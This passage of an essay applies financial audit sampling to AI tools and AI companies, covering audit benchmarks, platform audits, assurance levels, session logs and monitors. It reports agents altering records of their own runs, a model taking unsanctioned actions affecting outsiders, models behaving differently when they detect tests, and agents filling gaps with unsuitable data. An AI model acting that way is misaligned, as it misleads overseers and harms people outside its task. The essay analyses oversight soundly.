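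As in sequential sampling, the auditor also needs a valid rule for when to stop. Shekhar and colleagues derive one from an imaginary gambler. For each possible value m of the misstated share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. After each item,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Z − μ)]

where λ is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing the item, and μ is the average that Z should have if m is right. If m is the true share, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor therefore rules out every value of m whose gambler has reached $20. The remaining values form an interval that is valid at 95% confidence however often the auditor looks, and the auditor stops once it is narrow enough.

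For example, suppose the auditor draws items by recorded amount, m is 10% and the stake is −1. Each correct item multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1, so it takes 32 correct items in a row to rule out a misstatement of 10%, compared with 29 under attribute sampling.

In practice nobody knows in advance how accurate the scores are, so the researchers propose drawing items by recorded amount alone and using the scores to correct for chance differences between the sample and the ledger. If the items drawn happen to have higher scores than the ledger as a whole, the method lowers the estimate. It bases the size of this adjustment on the results so far, and makes hardly any adjustment if the scores turn out to be useless.

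They tested these methods on simulated data, with 95% confidence and, in most of the tests, a target interval five percentage points wide. An auditor who gave every transaction the same chance of selection and relied on the bets alone had to examine all of them. Selecting transactions by amount required far fewer, and scores within 10% of the true taints reduced the number further. The reduction from scores of unknown quality was large when they were closely related to the taints and small when they were not.

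Every transaction in the simulations was misstated, by either 40 to 50% or 0.1 to 1%, whereas most balances in real ledgers are correct. An interval of five percentage points on $10 million is $500,000 wide, more than the $300,000 that the wholesaler's auditor could tolerate. The proof that the method is valid doesn't depend on the simulations, but it is still uncertain how much work the method would save in a real audit.

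Other researchers have used neural networks to choose the sample directly. Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks*, trained a network on 238,894 payments by the city of Philadelphia and 72,814 by Chicago. The network summarized each city's payments in 16 to 128 typical patterns, which the researchers proposed as a representative audit sample. These patterns could show an auditor who is new to a client what kinds of payment it makes. But the sample isn't random, so the auditor can't project errors from it to all the payments, and it will probably miss a false payment that resembles a common type.

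### What firms use language models for

Language models can read the contracts, minutes and invoices behind the entries, which earlier audit software could do only in a limited way. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of automated tools, the six largest British audit firms told the regulator in 2024 that they had used data analytics on journal entries and revenue for several years, and that some of their tools now used machine learning to look for unusual patterns in full populations. Their use of generative AI was limited to chatbots and similar productivity tools.

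Less than two years later, the list of uses had grown. According to Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026), the FRC says that auditors now use AI to summarize minutes, translate documents, categorize contracts, check the accuracy of financial statements, and match supporting documents with samples. The list does not show how many audits involve these uses or how much auditors rely on the results.

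The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes in detail how a firm might use such a tool to review sales contracts. The firm is hypothetical. The steps are as follows:

1. Software divides each contract into numbered passages, so that the model can cite its sources.
2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate a risk, such as bonuses, refunds or contingent payments.
3. In a separate step, the model evaluates the passages that require judgment, for instance on when control of the goods passes to the customer.
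4. An ordinary calculation adds up the risk indicators to give each contract a score.
5. A human auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold.

The tool can refer doubtful passages to the auditor. It is "agentic" in a limited sense, because it carries out several steps by itself, but in a sequence that people designed. A more autonomous agent could also plan the steps.

The tool processes every contract, but a person examines only the selected ones. The FRC warns that AI procedures covering a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing would, and says it may be impossible to compare the two numerically. A firm that advertises 100% coverage may therefore have weaker evidence about each contract than an auditor who reads 50 closely has about those 50.

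### Tests on audit workpapers

In early tests, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could identify errors in financial statements when they had the transaction data. The models were weaker at explaining the errors clearly and citing the relevant accounting standard.

A newer test covers much more of a junior auditor's job. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, created six artificial companies with an average of 179 files each, and asked eleven models to complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors document their tests. Each model tried every workpaper eight times. A workpaper passed only if it met all the grading criteria, about ten on average. These are the results for five of the models:

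| Model | Maker | Workpapers passed | Single criteria met | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69% | 96% | $3.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66% | 95% | $6.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 44% | 91% | $2.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33% | 88% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 28% | 88% | $1.80 |

The two measures of success differ widely because small error rates compound. If a model has a 96% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will meet all of ten criteria only about two thirds of the time.

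Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44% of the workpapers. If its failures had been spread randomly across the workpapers, the figure would have been about 5%. It evidently does some workpapers reliably and has persistent trouble with others, so running the same model again is not an independent check.

Auditors who reviewed the agents' work found four recurring errors. Some agents added figures to a table without considering the effect on the total. Others looked at the most obvious document and concluded that the information didn't exist, when it was in another file. Agents also filled in procedures with whatever data they had instead of reporting that the right data were missing. Finally, agents checked customers' payments against a report prepared by the client instead of a bank statement, an error that would leave fraud at a company like Wirecard undetected however many payments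 they checked.

The agents' median running times were seven to twelve minutes, while auditors estimated that a person would take two to twelve hours to prepare the same workpapers. The estimates exclude senior review and corrections. Review may take longer than usual because the agents documented their steps at length, often in sentence fragments, and were less clear about what the evidence showed.

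Modus Audit, which employed several of the researchers, supported the study. The artificial clients mostly supplied complete and consistent files, and the test was not designed to include managers who forge documents or refuse access. The study therefore measures how well agents carry out specified procedures, but provides little evidence of whether they would catch a determined fraudster.

### Whether AI has improved audits

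The best-known evidence on real audits from before these tools comes from *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022). The study used more than 310,000 résumés to measure how many AI specialists the 36 largest audit firms employed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent investment in AI was associated with a 5% lower likelihood that a client would later have to restate its accounts. The same increase was associated with 0.9% lower fees and, after four years, 7.1% fewer accounting employees.

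These figures are encouraging, but they are correlations. A firm that hires AI specialists may also be improving its training or dropping risky clients, and it may not use the specialists' tools on a given audit. Restatements count only the misstatements that somebody found, so a firm whose audits missed more of them could look better for a while.

Firms could produce more direct evidence, since they know which teams used which tools. But the FRC found that in 2024 none of the six largest firms formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. This finding covers all automated tools. The firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage teams to use a tool whether or not it helps. The firms said they were working on better monitoring.

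### Regulators' guidance

The FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits together with that review. The guidance mainly covered how to implement and document an AI tool, and Bloomberg Tax's *UK Accounting Firms Get First Guidance on Using AI in Audits* (2025) reported that it added no new requirements.

The guidance of March 2026 deals more with what can go wrong. The FRC names three risks: the output may be deficient, people may misuse a good output, or the firm's method may not meet auditing standards even if everything works as intended. The FRC allows a firm to tolerate more errors from an AI procedure if the overall audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. This is sensible, but a firm can apply it only if it knows roughly how often the tool errs and how much risk the alternatives leave, and few firms seem to have measured either.

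The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that accountability for AI tools and the quality of audits "remains unchanged". An auditor who signs an opinion cannot blame the model or its maker for a missed misstatement.

### Who checks the AI's work

How much of an AI tool's work a person checks depends on how the tool is used. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarizes board minutes, the auditor still reads the minutes. In the contract example, nobody routinely checks whether the tool has classified each contract correctly. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and watches for signs of trouble while testing the selected contracts. Otherwise, the firm relies on tests it ran before releasing the tool.

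Those tests are themselves a sample, drawn from other contracts and possibly other companies. They are also weaker evidence than the test decks of the 1960s, because a language model can pass a workpaper on one attempt and fail the same one on the next. Updates can also make old results obsolete. In the 2025 review, most firms retested a tool only when it changed, and one also required a new test at least every three years.

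A second model can do some of the checking. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same completed workpapers to review and correct. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the share that passed every criterion from 29% to 62%. All ten improved the average but made some workpapers worse. The graders checked only selected parts of each workpaper, so the rest of a passing workpaper could still contain errors.

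An audit team could instead draw its own random sample from the items the tool has cleared. Suppose a company has 2,000 sales contracts, 40 of which have misstated revenue. If the tool works as it did in testing, it might flag 100 contracts, including 36 of the 40. A random sample of 60 from the other 1,900 would have only a 12% chance of including at least one of the four it missed. But if the tool works poorly on this company's contracts and misses 30, the same size sample would have a 62% chance of including at least one. A small sample is therefore a reasonable check for serious failures of the tool, but it is unlikely to catch occasional mistakes.

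The reviewer must also be able to recognise a mistake. People tend to trust a machine's answer, a problem known as automation bias, and language models sound confident even when they are wrong. In *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the commentator Clark complains that the FRC's guidance gives automation bias a single paragraph. The guidance mentions the bias in several places, but only briefly.

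One remedy, which the FRC suggests for some uses, is for reviewers to form their own view and compare the tool's output with it. This works best if they form that view before seeing the output, but doing so takes up much of the time the tool would have saved on those items.

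## Auditing AI deployments with methods from financial audit

Accounting firms already use their sampling methods outside company accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. These platforms must also pay an outside auditor to check whether they comply with the law, and most of them hired firms that also audit company accounts.

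The rules for these audits draw heavily on accounting. Auditors must give a "reasonable level of assurance", set a materiality threshold, and consider inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, much as in the audit risk model. They must also justify their sample sizes and selection methods.

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, studied the platforms' first risk assessments and the first audit reports. The auditors described their sampling like this:

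| Auditor | Platforms | Sampling method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EY | Apple, Google, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat | Attribute sampling, with sizes based on the population |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress, Amazon | Random sampling, with larger samples for riskier controls |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com, Bing, Zalando | Both statistical and nonstatistical |
| FTI Consulting | X | Random sampling |
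| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Nonstatistical |

### Samples of 25 without a balance

EY's reports give the most detail. When a population had more than 250 items, EY might test 25 of them. For smaller populations, it tested 10%, with a minimum of five items. It checked whether each item had the required attribute. If EY found an exception in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items.

A sample of 25 without exceptions shows with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 11.3%. One exception in a sample of 40 gives the same limit, so the extra 15 items were probably chosen to keep the limit unchanged. On a platform that handles a million complaints a year, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 113,000 mishandled complaints.

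Samples of this size are normal in financial audits, where firms test controls with 22 to 59 items. But a financial auditor can follow the test of controls with a substantive test, which puts an upper limit on the dollar amount of misstatement. EY explains in its reports that no other sampling approach applied on the platforms, because the populations had no quantitative dimension such as a monetary balance. The platform audits therefore have to rely more on the attribute sample.

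Some platform records include a quantity that could replace dollars, such as views. An auditor could sample views instead of posts, so that a post with a million views would be 1,000 times as likely to be selected as one with 1,000. The result would be an upper limit on the share of views that went to illegal content. This would suit disinformation, which does more harm the more people see it, but not death threats, which can do serious harm even when only one person sees them.

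Sekwenz and colleagues criticised the auditors mainly for what they did not explain. EY did not state which attributes it had tested or which risk each one related to. Deloitte wrote that it used mathematical models to set its sample sizes, but did not name them or say when it had relied on judgment instead. In Zalando's audit, Deloitte tested 16 notices against a 30-day limit for replies. Even if all 16 had met the limit, up to 17% of the other notices could have missed it.

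Sekwenz and colleagues also note that a sample drawn from the posts that users can see contains none of the posts that the platform has removed, so it provides no evidence about wrongful removals. Another problem is that two people may disagree about whether a post is illegal, which seldom happens with the price on an invoice. A larger sample would not help with such disagreements, because they are a nonsampling risk. The researchers suggest that two people classify each post and that a panel of experts settle any disagreements.

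### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They draw on food safety, aviation and computer security, but say financial auditing offers perhaps the richest set of analogies. They want auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to compare the companies' practices with the relevant standards.

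The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor accepts without checking. It also gives its own cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What the audit cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Use of the model, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
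| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Every system and decision, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new kinds of deception |

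They recommend the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible when they wrote. At the second level, the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, whereas a financial auditor's reasonable assurance is supposed to cover fraud as well as error. A second-level audit would probably have missed the fraud at McKesson & Robbins. However, the column listing what an audit cannot detect states the audit's limits more openly than most financial audit reports do.

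Work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows roughly what the lowest level looks like. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1, a model made by Anthropic, could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR later studied the automation of research at Anthropic with much more internal information.

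Brundage and colleagues also want institutions like those around financial audit, including accreditation for auditors, limits on staff moving between auditing firms and AI companies, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, a change that has never been made in financial audit.

### The agreement of December 2026

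On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including some to ensure that models do not access digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

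Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. Unusually, the auditors will start work a month before the standards for the controls are due. The companies will also write those standards themselves, whereas a financial auditor compares accounts with rules that the client did not write.

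The agreement does resemble financial audit in giving independent directors a role, which the SEC recommended after McKesson & Robbins. How much the audits will reveal depends on what the auditors can examine, so it matters how an AI system's records compare with a ledger.

### Who writes the logs

The closest thing to a ledger in an AI deployment is the log of its sessions, the conversations and tasks it has handled. A log can record each request, answer and action, such as sending an email. The company's software writes the log, much as an audit client's software writes the ledger.

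An auditor can check that a ledger is complete because the opening balance, debits and credits must produce the closing balance. Session logs have no double entry, so the auditor needs another total to compare them with. Billing records are one possibility, since customers often pay by the amount of text processed. Another is what Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power.

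Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its logs and training records account for 6.9 million. The auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other 300,000 chip-hours. They may have been idle, under repair, or running a model that the company did not mention. Vasarhelyi's equations for telephone billing linked minutes to dollars in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically hard, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures on trust.

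Which logs an auditor samples matters as much as whether those logs are complete. AI companies run many models, including experimental ones that only employees use and that may have broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who samples only customers' sessions could correctly find the public product safe but miss a more dangerous system inside the company. WorldCom's auditor made a comparable mistake when it sampled from a list of authorised projects that did not include the false entries.

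An AI agent that works on a company's computers may be able to change files there, including the records of its own work. Accountants have not had to deal with this in a ledger, because invoices have no way to change the sales book. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The old rule about separating duties applies directly, so whoever does the work should not control the record of it. A log on a separate system, which the agent can neither write to nor delete from, is equivalent to the read-only monitor at Siemens.

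### What could replace a letter from the bank

Outside evidence exposed Wirecard, and letters to customers would probably have exposed McKesson & Robbins. Some actions by AI systems leave similar evidence. If the garden-tools wholesaler uses an AI agent for customer service and the log records a $1,200 refund, the wholesaler's bank can confirm whether the money left. If an agent reports that it has corrected a program and all the tests pass, the auditor can rerun the tests. A cloud provider that rents chips to an AI company can confirm how many it supplied.

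Much of what an AI system does leaves no reliable evidence with an outside party. If a chatbot gives somebody wrong medical advice, the only other party is the user, who may not know the advice was wrong. A bank can confirm a customer's balance because it knows how much money the customer has, but a user's satisfaction does not show that an answer was right. Writing to users would also raise privacy problems, much as department stores once objected to auditors' letters to their customers.

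At the second assurance level, auditors would check safety claims by rerunning a sample of the company's own safety tests, confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use, and interviewing staff in several departments. This is better than relying on a questionnaire, which resembles the signed certificate that the Kingston Cotton Mill's auditors accepted as evidence of its stock. These checks still depend on evidence from inside the company, so Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. The history of financial fraud supports this proposal, since insiders often reported the fraud.

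### Materiality when a single act can matter most

Financial auditors can set a threshold because every misstatement can be measured in money, so a thousand errors of $10 are as large as one error of $10,000. Nobody has a comparable unit for the errors AI systems make, and counting them is not enough, because a thousand misspelled names do less harm than one deleted hospital database.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

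AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the 21% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. But even if only one run in 43 had affected outsiders, an auditor could hardly have called it immaterial.

Financial auditors examine every item that could by itself exceed the amount of misstatement they can tolerate, and sample the rest. An auditor of AI deployments could likewise read every session in which the system was able to move money, delete data or reach computers outside the company, and sample the others. If 20,000 of 10 million sessions fit that description, reading them at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, much less than the 21,000 hours that Price, Waterhouse spent auditing McKesson & Robbins for 1937.

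Sorting sessions by risk in advance can miss dangerous ones that look harmless, just as a monetary unit sample has little chance of selecting a $500,000 debt recorded as $5,000. A conversation in which a user asks for medical advice, for example, needs no special permissions. SEC staff warned that a small misstatement can be material because of its consequences, and for AI systems this exception may be the norm.

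### What 3,000 clean sessions show

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of the 10 million sessions at random, reads them all, and finds no fault. If 0.1% of all sessions were faulty, the chance of this result would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.0497

The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 0.1%, a much tighter limit than EY's samples of 25 could provide. But almost 10,000 of the 10 million sessions could still be faulty.

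Lower limits soon become expensive:

| Sessions read, all without fault | Upper limit on faults among 10 million | Reading time at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 295,000 | 100 | 49,000 hours |
| 2.6 million | 10 | 430,000 hours |

The answer to Carman's question is even less reassuring. If 20 of the 10 million sessions involved a serious act, the sample of 3,000 had only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. The clean sample is therefore almost no evidence that the system has never committed a serious act.

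Some AI safety claims are that something never happened, which a random sample cannot establish. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. One is that its models, while in use inside the company, never attempted to subvert the developer's means of controlling them. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with deep and lasting access.

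Instead of drawing a larger sample, an auditor can have software read every session. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. This is full-population testing, so the auditor again faces many false alarms and does not know what share of real faults the monitor flags. AISI also found in its tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

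As with the tool for reading contracts, a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag can show whether it is missing many faulty ones. If it missed 10,000 faulty sessions, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but if it missed only 20, the sample would almost certainly include none of them.

As in financial audit, these figures hold only if the reader recognises a fault, and it may take an expert to spot a security flaw in code written by an AI system. If readers notice only half the faults they see, there could still be as many as 20,000 faulty sessions when they report no faults in 3,000.

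### A sample from a model that has been replaced

A financial auditor gives an opinion on a year that has ended. The ledger is closed, so the population of entries stays the same during the audit. People who rely on an audit of an AI system mostly want to know what the system will do next month, and the company may have changed it by then.

Other parts of an AI deployment can change besides the model, and these changes can alter how the system behaves even when the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use and the filters around it. They write that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

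New models also arrive quickly. METR published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 but had made the observations by 23 September, on an early version of the model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, the preceding version. The institute had tested Claude Mythos 5, but nobody could assume that those results applied to 5.1.

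Suppose the 10 million sessions come from five successive versions, with 2 million each, and the auditor's sample of 3,000 is spread evenly across them. The limit of 0.1% is still correct for the whole period. For the latest version alone, the auditor has only 600 sessions, which give a limit of 0.5%. The auditor could also use the older sessions but give them less weight, as some statisticians propose for last year's audit samples. This requires evidence that the versions behave alike, for instance from running them on the same requests.

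Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review a company's management perhaps once a year and its new models at each release, while software monitored the configuration continuously. An audit conclusion would lapse when its assumptions no longer held. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data, incident handling, and repeated authorization. This is close to continuous auditing, which outside auditors of company accounts rarely adopted because of its cost. AI companies have more reason to pay for it because their systems change faster than a purchasing department does.

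### When the system can tell that it is being tested

Unlike a ledger, an AI system may itself recognise that it is being audited. In financial audits, the people who keep the ledger may prepare for the auditor, but the ledger itself does not react. Clerks learned from old pencil ticks which months the auditors preferred, and HealthSouth's staff kept false entries below the amount they thought the auditors examined.

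凤凰网科技 reports that in a test by AISI before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. That figure does not show whether the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit is more informative because the company used tools that examine the model's internal states. cheema (2026) discusses the results on the forum LessWrong in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The tools connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

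The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic did little to estimate the direction or size of the effect that evaluation awareness had on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for that effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem, listing among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

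This weakens test decks much more than it weakens sampling from logs. An artificial test case can differ from real work in ways the model can detect. The auditor draws a logged session at random after it has ended, so the model had no signal that this particular session would be examined.

Auditors need artificial tests as well as logs, because the situations that worry people most are rare or absent in ordinary sessions. For example, an auditor cannot wait for a real emergency to find out whether a system would accept an order to shut down. The auditor can at least compare how the system handles similar tasks in tests and in real use. If it follows the rules noticeably more often in tests, the test results are too favourable.

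### Assurance or comfort

The best argument for audits is that they can check AI companies' claims without making confidential material public. The companies have good reasons not to publish their models, their customers' conversations or the details of their security, so outsiders cannot check most claims themselves. An auditor can examine this material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors have done for well over a century. Customers, insurers and government agencies could then share one careful examination instead of each making a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues add that British and American government institutes have already found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers then fixed them.

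Audits could also make careful companies easier to recognise. If nobody checks, a company that spends little on safety can make the same claims as one that spends a lot.

Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) contains the best-known objection. Power studied how auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, universities and local government. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to audit. An audit reassures the public, who can rarely see how much the auditor checked. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing, so failures seldom lead them to doubt the practice itself.

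Parts of the record on AI and online platforms fit this description. Readers of the platform audits cannot tell which attributes EY tested. Under the December agreement, a company can meet its first deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. One sample conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing* is that the company followed its own release procedure, which is little evidence that the procedure was any good. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn of audits that become "compliance theater". Their remedy includes a body that audits the auditors, but Power's argument would apply to that body as well.

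The objection is weaker when auditors examine the work directly and publish numbers. If they define a fault, list the systems covered, and report finding no faults in 3,000 random sessions, readers can calculate that 10,000 faults could remain. That number may alarm readers, but they know what the auditors checked. They could not do this calculation from a report that the company has "appropriate controls."

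An overseer could also measure how well the auditors read by planting known faults among the sessions, as researchers planted false entries in ledgers, and counting how many the auditors report. If they found 12 of 40, their clean samples would deserve much less confidence than the formula implies. The result would hold only for the kinds of fault the overseer planted, but it would help identify auditors who had read the sessions carelessly.
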